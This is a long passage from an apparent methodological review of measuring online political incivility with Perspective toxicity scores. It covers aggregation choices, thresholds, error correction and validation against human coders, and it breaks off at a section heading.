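To measure political incivility, Hopp and colleagues trained a program to pick out political posts and ignored the rest. This left about 16,500 of 1.6 million messages, or 1%, and excluded many respondents. Of 783 people, only 442 had complete survey answers and at least one political post on Facebook, and only 270 had complete answers and at least one on Twitter.

Such filters make mistakes. Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues (2026), in *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates*, compared Truth Social, the platform Donald Trump founded, with three conservative forums on Reddit. In a hand-labelled sample of 400 posts, 78% of those marked as political by their filter were political, so about a fifth of the material may have been about something else. They also dropped duplicates, posts without valid dates, and posts that contained only links, emojis or mentions. This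 removed 43% of one Truth Social dataset but about 10% of one Reddit forum. Link-only posts would presumably score low, so dropping them raises a platform's average, especially where people share a lot of links.

Replies tend to score higher than original posts. *F*** You Biden* (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) scored 261,501 posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election and 2.4 million direct replies to them. The median toxicity score was 0.129 for Democratic-leaning posts and 0.199 for the replies to them, and 0.144 for Republican-leaning posts and 0.178 for the replies to them. A person's score will therefore depend partly on how much of their activity is replying.

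Moderators remove some of the worst posts before researchers can collect them, which makes well-moderated forums and the people who post there look less toxic than they are. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) recovered some of these posts from moderators' logs for *Taming toxic talk*, a study of whether talking to a chatbot made Reddit users less toxic.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count repeated posts, since someone who pastes one insult under fifty posts has insulted people fifty times with the same text. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* removes such duplicates and appears to score each user's combined text rather than average the scores of separate posts. But if Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, most of what a prolific user wrote would not affect the result.

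### Which attributes to use

Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and report that researchers generally keep only the toxicity score. Those who use several attributes must either combine them or report each one separately.

A post that says "I'll break your legs" might score 0.90 for threat, 0.20 for insult, and 0.05 each for profanity and identity attack. The average is 0.30 and the highest score is 0.90, which is the better summary for a post like this. Averaging makes sense if a post with three kinds of incivility is worse than a post with one. Taking the highest score makes sense if any one kind is enough to make a post uncivil, as it is when human coders look for name-calling, vulgarity and so on.

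*Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023) follows the highest-attribute rule and counts a comment as toxic if any of six attributes reaches 0.8. This rule can produce more false positives than any single attribute. If each attribute wrongly flags 1% of civil comments, the rule wrongly flags between 1% and 6%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

When Hopp and colleagues checked Perspective against human coders, they counted a post as uncivil if any of four attributes exceeded 0.50. For their final measure, they averaged the four scores. They therefore checked a slightly different measure from the one they analysed.

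### Reducing many scores to one

Two users might each have 20 posts. All of user A's posts score 0.10. User B has 19 posts scoring 0.05 and one scoring 0.95.

| Statistic | A | B | Question it suits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.095 | How uncivil is this person on average? | A step from 0.05 to 0.10 matters as much as one from 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Median | 0.10 | 0.05 | What is a typical post like? | Bad posts don't matter unless they make up about half |
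| 90th percentile | 0.10 | 0.05 | How bad are the person's worse posts? | Outbursts rarer than one post in ten don't matter |
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.95 | Has this person ever posted something this bad? | A single high score is not an error, and people have similar numbers of posts |
| Share above 0.5 | 0% | 5% | How often is this person uncivil? | The threshold separates civil posts from uncivil ones |
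| Count above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | How much incivility does this person produce? | The threshold works, and researchers observed everyone for equally long |

A has a slightly higher mean, while B has a higher maximum, share and count. Most people reading the posts would presumably rank B higher too, since A has probably written nothing objectionable and B has probably insulted someone.

The mean is misleading here because it treats small differences between low scores as accurate. If the scores were accurate probabilities, A would have 2.0 expected uncivil posts and B would have 1.9. But Perspective's scores are too high for ordinary material, as the previous section explained. With that section's formula and a base rate of 5%, a score of 0.10 becomes a probability of 0.006, 0.05 becomes 0.003 and 0.95 becomes 0.50. A then has 0.12 expected uncivil posts and B has 0.55, so taking the mean of the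 corrected probabilities reverses the ranking.

The maximum score tends to rise with the number of posts. If a classifier wrongly flags 3% of civil posts, and its errors are independent, someone who is always civil has a 26% chance of at least one flag after 10 posts and a 95% chance after 100. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), which covers Reddit threads about technology-facilitated abuse, reports both whether each thread contains at least one flagged comment and how many it contains. Long threads are more likely to contain at least one, even if their tone is no worse.

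*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) describes a stricter maximum rule, under which one comment scoring above 0.9 for severe toxicity is enough to label an account abusive. At a threshold of 0.8, 72% of flagged comments from abusive accounts were truly toxic, compared with 29% of those from other accounts, so a single flag is much weaker evidence against someone who is usually civil.

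To score a platform, researchers also have to choose between averaging over posts and averaging over people. Suppose nine people write 10 posts each that all score 0.10, and a tenth person writes 910 posts that all score 0.30. The average post scores 0.28, but the average person scores 0.12. Such imbalances are common. In Wang and colleagues' data, 2,695 Truth Social users wrote 476,119 posts, while 65,917 people wrote a similar number on the largest Reddit forum.

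For a feed, what matters is what people saw. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest weights each item by its views:

prevalence = Σ(views × label) ÷ Σ views,

where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If 2 of 100 posts are uncivil and get 500 views each, while the other 98 get 50 each, 2% of the posts are uncivil but 17% of the views go to uncivil posts.

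### Weighting by how often people post

Hopp and colleagues objected to a plain average because it ignores volume. Someone with a single post scoring 1.00 would rank above someone with 20 posts averaging 0.95, although the second person probably does more harm to the discussion. Their survey also asked how often people were uncivil, so they wanted a behavioural measure that reflected frequency. They multiplied each person's mean score by a weight:

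final score = mean score × log(1 + p),

where p is the person's number of political posts per year of activity on the platform. The logarithm keeps a few extremely active people from dominating, and adding 1 keeps the weight from going negative. The logarithm must be the natural one, because the largest weight, 5.42, then corresponds to about 225 posts a year. In base 10 it would mean over 260,000.

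The weight works as intended in their own example, but it also lets a frequent poster outrank someone whose posts have a higher average score. Ten posts a year averaging 0.30 give 0.30 × log(11) = 0.72, while 200 posts averaging 0.14 give 0.14 × log(201) = 0.74. The second person ranks higher with less than half the average score. The same happens in the illustration that Hopp and colleagues give, where a person with the highest observed posting rate and average profanity gets 1.03, while one with an average weight and nearly the maximum profanity gets 0.73.

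This result would be defensible if the means were accurate probabilities. The first person would then write 3 uncivil posts a year and the second 28, so the second would add more incivility to the platform. But the simple product of posts and mean score would then be a better measure, because it would give the expected number of uncivil posts, while the logarithmic version is neither a rate nor a count.

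It also depends on an arbitrary unit of time. If p is posts per month, the same two people, behaving the same way, score 0.18 and 0.40, and a near tie becomes a ratio of more than two to one.

Combining attributes creates another problem. Hopp and colleagues multiplied all four of a person's attribute means by the same weight, which ranged from 0.08 to 5.42 across people. Even unrelated attributes would tend to correlate after that, because frequent posters would score higher on all four. Reporting tone and volume as separate variables avoids all these problems.

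### People with few posts

User B's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, so the standard error of B's mean over 20 posts is 0.20 ÷ √20, or about 0.045. That is about nine times the 0.005 gap between A's and B's means, so 20 posts are far too few to rank the two users, even if the mean were the right statistic.

Many studies use fewer texts per person. Hopp and colleagues included anyone with at least one political post. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023), on misinformation and toxicity on Reddit, sets a minimum of 5 comments per user and 100 per forum. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025), which averages scores from the open classifier Detoxify, sets no minimum but reports similar results after excluding users with only one post. Those users made up less than 7% of the total, so excluding them could hardly have changed the results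 much.

*On the Stability of Online Language Features* (2015) gives some idea of how much text a stable score for one person requires. It compares language measures computed from 100 of a person's messages with those from smaller batches. Personality scores based on word counts needed about 200 tweets before their average variation fell below 10 percentile points. Incivility is rarer than most of the words that go into such scores, so a stable incivility score probably requires more tweets.

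A minimum number of posts wastes data and excludes quiet people. An alternative is to pull each person's mean towards the overall mean, and to pull harder when there are fewer posts:

adjusted mean = (n × person's mean + k × overall mean) ÷ (n + k).

Here n is the number of posts, and k is the variance of scores within a person divided by the variance of true averages between people. Suppose the overall mean is 0.10 and the standard deviations are 0.20 within people and 0.05 between them, so k = 16. The person with one post at 1.00 gets 0.15, and the person with 20 posts at 0.95 gets 0.57. This corrects the ranking that concerned Hopp and colleagues, while still estimating average tone. Statistical models with user random effects, such as the one Wang and colleagues fitted, make this kind of adjustment automatically.

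The same k gives the reliability of unadjusted means, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between people. That share is n ÷ (n + k), or 0.24 for 5 posts, 0.56 for 20 and 0.86 for 100. With 5 posts per person, a perfect correlation between incivility and another trait would appear as about 0.49, even if the researcher measured the other trait without error.

### Choosing a threshold

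Reporting the share or number of toxic texts requires a threshold, and researchers have used very different thresholds. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025), a study of political podcasts, uses 0.7, based on Jigsaw's advice on supporting human moderators.

| Study | Attribute | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* | Toxicity, Hindi text | 0.2 | Higher F1 than at 0.1 |
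| *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* | Six, separately | 0.5 | Earlier studies |
| Foote and colleagues | Toxicity | 0.5 for outcomes, 0.7 or 0.85 for recruitment | Earlier studies, for recruitment |
| *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* | Toxicity | 0.7 | Jigsaw's advice, then checks |
| *Toxic comments reduce the activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* | Any of six | 0.8 | "8 out of 10 raters", repeated from 0.2 to 0.9 |
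| *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* | Severe toxicity | 0.8 | Earlier studies, favouring precision over recall |

The right threshold depends on the purpose. Foote and colleagues wanted to avoid approaching innocent people about their behaviour, so they required both that moderators had removed the comment and that it had a high score, 0.85 if the removal was automatic and 0.7 if a human had made it. Someone who wants to find every possible threat for a person to review should set the threshold much lower.

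The estimated prevalence of toxic posts is correct when the classifier wrongly flags as many posts as it misses, because the two kinds of error then cancel out. The threshold with the highest F1 score does not necessarily balance these errors.

Checking only the flagged texts is not enough to choose a threshold. In *Toxicity Begets Toxicity*, the language model GPT-4o classified 86% of the key segments scoring above 0.7 as toxic. That is evidence of good precision, but it doesn't show how much toxic speech scored below 0.7. Repeating the analysis at many thresholds, as the Wikipedia study does, shows whether the conclusion depends on the threshold, but not whether any of the thresholds measures incivility well.

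### How errors distort prevalence

Suppose that 2% of posts are uncivil, and that a classifier flags 60% of them and 3% of the civil posts. Of 10,000 posts, 200 are uncivil, and the classifier flags 120 of them. It also flags 294 of the 9,800 civil posts. A researcher who counts the 414 flagged posts would report that 4.1% of posts are uncivil, about twice the true figure. Only 120 of the flagged posts (29%) are uncivil.

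Uncivil posts are so rare that the ones a classifier misses cannot offset its false positives. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about violations on Pinterest. When 0.1% of views involve a violation, a false positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of all detections are wrong.

False positives also make changes in the true rate look smaller. If the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the reported rate rises by only 28%, from 4.1% to 5.3%.

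A researcher who knows the error rates can undo the distortion. Let π be the base rate, r the classifier's recall, and f the share of civil posts that it wrongly flags. The reported share q is made up of correct and incorrect flags:

q = rπ + f(1 − π).

Expanding the right-hand side gives q = f + π(r − f), so

π = (q − f) ÷ (r − f).

In the example, the correction gives (0.0414 − 0.03) ÷ (0.60 − 0.03) = 0.02, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to language models used as judges.

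The difficulty is that r and f are themselves estimates. If the researcher puts f at 2% instead of 3%, the corrected rate is 3.7%. At 4% it is 0.25%, and at 4.5% it is negative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty, which in the symbols used here is

variance ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + π²r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ (r − f)².

Here n is the number of posts the classifier scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of civil and uncivil posts in a separate hand-labelled sample. Dividing by (r − f)² makes the correction unstable for a poor classifier, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about.

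In the example, an estimate from a million scored posts and a random sample of 1,000 hand-labelled ones has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so the 95% interval runs from about 0% to 4%. Counting the uncivil posts among the 1,000, without using the scores, gives a more precise estimate, with a standard error of 0.44 points.

In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) advise that a ready-made classifier is of limited use for a single estimate of how common incivility is, except to help choose which posts people should label when uncivil ones are rare. They consider it valuable when researchers label one dataset and then make estimates for many others, such as one for each week of a year.

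That requires something to stay the same between datasets. Researchers can assume that the proportion of toxic comments at each score stays the same, so if 30% of comments scoring 0.6 were toxic in the labelled data, 30% will be toxic in new data. Or they can assume that the distribution of scores stays the same among toxic comments and among non-toxic comments. The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on a version of the second assumption, since it carries r and f over unchanged. When the classifier is weak, a wrong assumption can produce a very large error. In one of Wu and Resnick's simulations, the true rate was 33% and the estimate was 98%.

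Wu and Resnick also applied both methods to comments on news stories in 2022, using 3,460 comments from August 2021, each labelled by five crowd workers. They estimated that 12.9% of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. Averaging Perspective's raw scores gave much higher figures for all three. Late in the year, whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic depended on the assumption used. Wu and Resnick lean towards assuming that scores keep their meaning, partly because those estimates changed little when Perspective's scores dropped abruptly in May 2022. They had fitted a separate curve for the new scores, but without relabelling any comments. Their findings are some reason to be wary of applying Rogan–Gladen to toxicity with error rates from another dataset.

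### Three studies from 2026

Foote and colleagues compared the comments that 893 people posted in the four weeks before and after moderators removed a toxic one. Neither people's mean toxicity nor their share of comments scoring at least 0.5 changed significantly compared with a control group. Using both statistics was sensible, because a person could stop the worst outbursts without becoming milder on average. The study also needed a control group, because people recruited after an outburst are likely to post comments that are less toxic a month later even if nothing is removed.

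Wang and colleagues used continuous scores for five attributes and found more toxicity on the Reddit forums than on Truth Social. As a check, they set all scores of 0.5 or below to zero, and the differences between platforms remained. The same step would give user A a mean of 0 and user B a mean of 0.0475. They argue that any bias in Perspective applies equally to both platforms and so doesn't affect comparisons between them. But in Wu and Resnick's data, a YouTube comment scoring 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter comment with the same score.

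Singh and colleagues compared median scores without setting a threshold, and applied the Mann–Whitney test, which depends only on the order of the scores. This suits scores that are better at ranking texts than at measuring probability. But with so many posts, even trivial differences are statistically significant. Republican posts scored higher than Democratic ones with p below one in a million, yet the effect size, Cliff's delta, was only 0.014. Delta is the chance that a random Republican post outscores a random Democratic one, minus the chance of the reverse, so the split was about 50.7% to 49.3%. Singh and colleagues call the asymmetry striking in their abstract, but later acknowledge that the overall effects are negligible.

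Their results for replies show how a summary can conceal the make-up of a group.

| Median toxicity of replies | To Democratic posts | To Republican posts |
|---|---|---|
| From the other party | 0.237 | 0.263 |
| From the same party | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| All replies | 0.199 | 0.178 |

Replies to Democratic posts were milder in both of the first two rows but harsher overall. This is because Republicans wrote 66% of the replies to Democratic posts, while Democrats wrote only 29% of the replies to Republican posts. Singh and colleagues rightly point to this difference in volume, but medians cannot show how much of the gap it explains. Means could, because an overall mean is the average of the group means, weighted by each group's share of the replies.

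## Testing the scores against human judgements of incivility

Perspective scores measure incivility only if they agree with the judgements of people who read the same texts. Researchers test this by asking coders to label or rate a sample without seeing the scores, then comparing the coders' judgements with the scores. They have drawn nearly opposite conclusions about Perspective from such tests. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the texts, but much of it comes from how researchers designed the tests.

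### Building a test

Incivility is rare in most material, but how rare depends on the definition. According to American University's *To Tweet or Not to Tweet*, Andrew Ballard and colleagues judged about 3% of nearly 5 million tweets by members of Congress to be uncivil. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) scored posts by US legislators with the open classifier Detoxify, set a threshold of 0.82 based on hand annotation, and counted 0.8% of tweets as uncivil. For *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), Törnberg and Chueri had a language model rate 13.8 million tweets by parliamentarians in 26 countries. It rated 5.1% as very or extremely uncivil and 22.4% as at least mildly uncivil.

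If 3% of tweets are uncivil, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 30 uncivil ones. If a classifier finds 18 of them, its estimated recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. Researchers therefore often oversample texts that are likely to be uncivil. They must then weight the results to match the original mix of texts, or the classifier will look much better than it is.

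For example, suppose 50,000 of a million tweets score above 0.5, and a researcher has people code 500 tweets from each side of that threshold.

| Score | Tweets coded | Uncivil tweets found | Tweets in the full set | Estimated uncivil tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 500 | 200 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 or below | 500 | 10 | 950,000 | 19,000 |

In the coded sample, the classifier flags 200 of the 210 uncivil tweets, a recall of 95%. In the full set it flags 20,000 of 39,000, a recall of 51%.

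Törnberg and Chueri made a correction of this kind. Their four coders labelled 1,195 tweets, about three quarters of which came from the two middle scores on the model's four-point scale. Those scores are the hardest to tell apart but make up only about 17% of all the tweets. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Agreement between the model and the coders was 0.74 in the sample and 0.80 after weighting, compared with 0.77 between two of the coders.

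The coding instructions determine which concept the scores are tested against. If coders apply Jigsaw's definition, the test can show whether Perspective reproduces human judgements of toxicity, but not whether toxicity is the same as incivility. Kim and colleagues wrote their own definition, which covers insults, profanity, name-calling, personal attacks and racist, sexist or xenophobic terms. This definition is closer to the research on incivility, but nearly everything it lists is visible in the wording, which makes it easier for a classifier to detect. The test would be harder if coders also looked for sarcasm or polite exclusion.

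Researchers usually check that coders agree before they rely on the labels. Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, trained ten students until they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.68 two weeks in a row. They also required a minimum on a second statistic, Gwet's AC1, because alpha can be low just because a label is rare. The coders then met to settle every disagreement, and sometimes agreed on a label that none of them had chosen alone. The alpha therefore describes the students' individual coding, not the final labels.

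Disagreement between raters also limits how closely any classifier's scores can match their ratings. Even a perfect measure could correlate with the ratings at no more than the square root of their reliability. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.8, the reliability of their average is 2 × 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.8), or 0.89, so the highest possible correlation with that average is 0.94.

The right statistic depends on what the researcher plans to do with the scores. Counting uncivil posts requires precision and recall at the chosen threshold, while a correlation suits research that uses the scores as a continuous measure of single texts. Neither is enough for comparing the averages of two groups, since a classifier can do well on both and still score one group's posts too high. Checking for that requires human ratings of posts from every group in the comparison. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Toxicity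 Detection API* (Muralikumar and colleagues, 2023) compared human ratings with Perspective's scores on three platforms.

### Three news programmes

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested average scores directly on 51 transcripts from February 2019. They took 17 each from *NewsHour* on the public broadcaster PBS, *The Rachel Maddow Show* on left-leaning MSNBC, and *Hannity* on right-leaning Fox News.

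A student read each transcript and marked the speaking turns that seemed notably civil or uncivil. The team then took 219 passages of about 200 words: 105 around an uncivil turn, 66 around a civil one and 48 chosen at random. Two other students rated how rude, hostile, quarrelsome and agitated each passage was, without knowing why it had been chosen. Each passage's score was the average of their ratings, from 1 (most civil) to 10 (most uncivil).

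The raters agreed well. Six pairs shared the work, and the correlation within pairs ranged from 0.65 to 0.86, with only one pair below 0.75. Perspective's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.51, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.60. That is far below the ceiling of about 0.94, so disagreement between raters explains little of the shortfall. (A news story reproduced in the AI Incident Database reported that Perspective and the raters agreed only 51% of the time. That is a misreading, because a correlation is not a rate of agreement.)

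The averages for the three programmes were as follows.

| | Passages: human rating | Passages: Perspective | Uncivil turns per transcript: human | Turns scoring 0.5 or more per transcript: Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 7.09 | 0.33 | 4.53 | 6.18 |
| MSNBC | 4.97 | 0.15 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| PBS | 3.87 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 1.41 |

Fox was the least civil by both human judgements and Perspective's scores. But people judged MSNBC less civil than PBS, and Perspective's scores reversed that order. The reversal is slight for the passages. Hede and colleagues call the difference of 0.02 statistically significant, but the 95% intervals overlap. The reversal is clearer for whole transcripts, where Perspective flagged nearly five times as many turns on PBS as on MSNBC.

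Of the 116 passages from Fox, 81 surrounded an uncivil turn, compared with 11 of the 59 from PBS, so the passages do not represent the programmes' usual tone. This does not undermine the comparison, since people and Perspective scored the same passages, but it probably made the correlation higher than it would be for random passages, because a sample with many extreme cases is easier to rank.

For whole transcripts, the correlation between the two counts of uvicil turns was only 0.29. With 51 transcripts, the confidence interval is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.52, and each human count rests on one student's reading. Still, agreement was worse than for single passages, when it should have been better if errors cancelled out over a 45-minute programme.

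One reason for the reversal is that Perspective missed sarcasm. In one MSNBC passage, the host jokes that the president, having proposed fireworks for the Fourth of July, will next announce that he invented baseball and rap music. The raters gave it 7.63 out of 10 and Perspective gave it 0.10. A Fox passage that calls people "psychos" and "too stupid to listen" got 8.13 from the raters and 0.80 from Perspective. Among passages that the raters scored below 6, Perspective's scores hardly varied with the ratings. The average ratings for both MSNBC and PBS fall in that range.

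Perspective also gave higher scores to sentences containing words that are ordinary in news. Hede and colleagues took 2,671 words from the programmes and put each into five short sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page." At least one sentence scored 0.5 or more for words such as "gay", "Muslim", "women", "killed" and "rape". Another 325 inoffensive words, including "child", "she", "president" and "Trump", had a smaller effect. Each had an average score more than two standard deviations above that of a reference set, a threshold of only about 0.11 (the reference average was 0.09 and the standard deviation 0.01).

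An extra 0.02 makes no difference to a moderator looking for comments above 0.8, but it is as large as the gap between the MSNBC and PBS passages. A single word presumably affects the score of a 200-word passage less than that of a six-word sentence, but news programmes use many such words. PBS had 1,708 segments containing at least one of the 325 words, and MSNBC had 723. PBS also had more segments with offensive words, often because a guest was describing something terrible. One guest, a teacher at a school where there had been a shooting, called arming teachers the "stupidest" idea she had ever heard.

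The length of the passages may also have lowered the correlation. If Perspective already ignored everything after the first 501 characters, it scored less than half of each passage. Frimer and colleagues give the maximum length as 3,000 characters, so either the lower limit came later or users did not know about it.

Hede and colleagues advise social scientists not to use Perspective to study incivility in political discourse. Evidence from three programmes in one month cannot support such a general conclusion, particularly about short posts. It does show that Perspective can rank two sources incorrectly by incivility when one of them is uncivil in an educated, ironic way.

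### TikTok videos and tweets about immigration

Perspective can agree closely with human judgements on transcribed speech. *Manual validation of toxicity detection* (Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin, 2025) tested it on transcripts of 100 random TikTok videos about the 2024 US election. Two annotators labelled each transcript as toxic or not, with a kappa of 0.79, and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Perspective's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were all 0.92.

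The high figures partly reflect the threshold. Biswas and colleagues counted a transcript as toxic if it scored above the median for their dataset, which makes about half of all transcripts toxic whatever they contain. The results are consistent with the annotators also calling 50 of the 100 transcripts toxic, and Perspective finding 46 of those and wrongly flagging 4 others. That is good agreement, although with 100 videos the 95% interval for accuracy is about 85% to 96%. But toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common in this material, so even a program that called every video toxic would have an F1 of 0.67.

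If 3% of tweets from Congress were uncivil, a classifier with the same error rates would still find 92% of them and wrongly flag 8% of the rest. Only about 26% of its flags would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.41. F1 can therefore fall by more than half without the classifier getting worse at telling toxic texts from others.

Like Hopp and colleagues, Biswas and colleagues tested a yes-or-no version of their measure but then analysed it as a continuous score. Their second test was closer to how researchers compare texts. Annotators judged whether the transcript of each of 100 videos was more toxic than its caption, and Perspective's scores counted as matching that judgement if the transcript scored at least 0.1 higher. Accuracy was 90%, but the contrast was easy because many captions were only hashtags, such as "#vote2024".

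Neither test separated rudeness from intolerance. Bianchi, Rossini and colleagues had students label 40,136 British and American tweets about immigration for four forms of incivility (profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination) and two of intolerance (discrimination and hostility). In the conference talk that Bruns summarised, Rossini reported that classifiers scored profanity and insults higher than discrimination. The talk appears to draw on the same collection of tweets.

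The gap Rossini found between profanity and discrimination is probably wider in ordinary tweets because of how Bianchi and colleagues chose their sample. Intolerant tweets are scarce, so the team used Perspective to oversample potentially toxic ones for about 60% of the collection, which made discriminatory tweets with low scores less likely to be included. Even so, discrimination was the most common label, on 10,437 tweets, compared with 4,074 for profanity.

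Language models can learn these categories: the best of those that Bianchi and colleagues trained on their students' labels had an average F1 of 0.77. The team also tested two existing classifiers, neither of them Perspective, and found nearly the reverse of Rossini's pattern. Both detected discrimination but mostly missed profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination, as one might expect of models trained to find hateful content. They also missed hostility, a label the team had made by combining several rarer ones. What a classifier detects depends heavily on what its raters were asked to label, and a hate speech classifier's score would be as misleading a measure of rudeness as Perspective's is of intolerance.

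### Tweets by members of Congress

Frimer and colleagues regard Perspective as a validated measure of incivility, citing a correlation of 0.627 between its scores and people's ratings. The correlation was 0.647 for Democratic raters and 0.581 for Republican raters, so it did not depend on one party's idea of rudeness.

That correlation is not much higher than the 0.51 that Hede and colleagues found for news passages. They reached the opposite conclusion after they also compared averages and found that Perspective reversed the order of two programmes.

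The same scores would look much worse to a researcher who judged them by F1. Suppose scores and human ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.627, and coders call a tweet uncivil if its rating is in the top few per cent. The best possible F1 then depends on what share of tweets count as uncivil.

| Share of tweets that are uncivil | Best F1 at any threshold | F1 from flagging every tweet |
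|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 3% | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.02 |

These figures are approximate because real scores are not exactly normally distributed. At a base rate of 3% to 5%, a correlation of 0.627 implies a best F1 of about 0.3. That base rate is about what Ballard's team found in Congress and what Törnberg and Chueri found for severe incivility across 26 countries. A classifier would get that F1 if it found half of the uncivil tweets and nearly four out of five of its flags were wrong. Correctly ranking a dull announcement below a sharp criticism raises the correlation, even though neither is uncivil, but it doesn't improve F1, which depends entirely on whether the classifier can pick out the few most uncivil tweets.

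The result also depends on what people coded. Frimer and colleagues define incivility as what observers typically find rude, so ratings by ordinary observers are a fair test of incivility in that sense. Calculating an F1 score requires labelling every tweet as civil or uncivil, and therefore a rule about where incivility begins. Törnberg and Chueri's rules class "The policy failed" as civil and "The minister is incompetent" as very uncivil. Coders can learn that distinction, but no Perspective attribute targets it. Counting mild incivility as uncivil would raise the share of uncivil tweets from 5.1% to 22.4%, which would change any classifier's F1 score.

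F1 is the relevant statistic for picking out uncivil tweets, and a value of about 0.3 would be too low. Frimer and colleagues instead compared yearly averages, which rose 23%, from 11.8 to 14.5. That rise could be real despite a low F1, because errors that are equally common every year do not affect the trend. However, a correlation of 0.627 for single tweets is not enough to prove that it is.

The percentage is the weakest part of the claim. It is calculated as if a score of 0 meant no incivility, but Frimer and colleagues' examples of low-incivility tweets score between 6.4 and 6.8. If a perfectly civil tweet typically scores 6.5, the average rose from 5.3 to 8.0 points above that baseline, an increase of 51%. The rise of 2.7 points is easier to defend. It is roughly a quarter of the scores' standard deviation, which was about 10.

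Part of the rise also reflects whose tweets were in the sample. Twitter supplied at most 3,240 tweets per account, so the earlier tweets of the most active politicians were missing, and active politicians tended to be more uncivil. When Frimer and colleagues allowed for differences between politicians, the trend fell from 0.33 points a year to 0.23.

### When averaging cancels errors

Averages can be much more accurate than single scores, but only if the errors differ from text to text. Suppose that each score equals a constant, plus a multiple of the text's true incivility, plus an error with standard deviation σ. If the errors of any two texts in the same group correlate at ρ, then the variance of the error in the group's average is

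σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n],

where n is the number of texts. The second term shrinks as n grows, but ρ does not.

For the tweets from Congress, a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.627 imply an error of about 7.8 points per tweet. If the errors are unrelated, averaging about 118,000 tweets per year reduces the error in a yearly average to 0.02 points, which is small enough to ignore. But if the correlation between errors within a year (ρ) is just 0.01, the error in the yearly average is 0.78 points, and collecting more tweets will not reduce it. The error in the difference between two years is then about 1.1 points, or about 40% of a 2.7-point rise.

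Errors correlate when the texts in a group share something that misleads the classifier. The hosts and guests on MSNBC tended to be sarcastic, while those on PBS discussed the same subject matter. In Congress, the shared feature could be talk about Donald Trump. Frimer and colleagues found that tweets addressing or discussing Trump accounted for part of the rise. Many of these tweets were presumably rude. But "Trump" and "president" are among the 325 inoffensive words that raised scores in Hede and colleagues' test sentences, so some of the rise could come from the name alone.

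Several findings suggest that the rise is nevertheless mostly real. It remained when Frimer and colleagues controlled for mentions of Trump, and it generally appeared with three other measures, based on hate speech, uncivil words and swear words. Speeches in Congress showed no such rise, although members presumably discussed many of the same subjects there. Perspective's model is also unlikely to have caused the rise by changing while the tweets were being scored, because the team's program scored one text per second and could have processed them all in about 15 days. The most direct test would still be to have people rate random tweets from each year and see whether their average ratings rise by a similar amount.

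Average toxicity scores can work for some comparisons and fail for others. Törnberg and Chueri repeated their analysis using average Perspective scores instead of the language model's ratings. Populist parties again came out as less civil than others, and governing parties as more civil than the opposition. But the language model's ratings had shown severe incivility rising from about 2.7% of tweets in 2017 to 5.8% in 2021–2022, and Perspective's averages showed no rise.

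They attribute the difference to undisclosed changes in Perspective and its weakness in some languages. That may be right, but changes to Perspective can distort a trend only if different versions scored the tweets from different years. They are also somewhat selective in counting Perspective's agreement on parties as confirmation and its disagreement on time as a fault in Perspective. Their coders' labels are good evidence for the language model's ratings of individual tweets but, as with Frimer and colleagues, do not directly test the trend.

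Large differences in incivility are the most likely to show up in the scores despite shared errors. Perspective correctly identified Fox as the least civil of the three programmes, where the gap in human ratings was more than two points out of ten, but it did not correctly rank MSNBC and PBS, which were one point apart.

The same reasoning applies to scores for individual people, because their habits of speech recur across their posts. Someone who insults people through mock praise will get low scores on post after post, while someone who swears affectionately at friends will get high ones. With a thousand posts from each, a researcher would have very stable averages but would rank the two people in the wrong order.

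## Whose judgement the scores reflect, and which comparisons they distort

Researchers check Perspective's scores against human ratings, but people often disagree about the same text. Some raters are careless, and others differ because of who they are, what they believe or which party they support. Averaging the ratings hides these differences. Classifiers can also make larger errors for some groups of speakers or targets than for others, which can distort a comparison even when the scores are fairly accurate overall.

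### How often readers disagree

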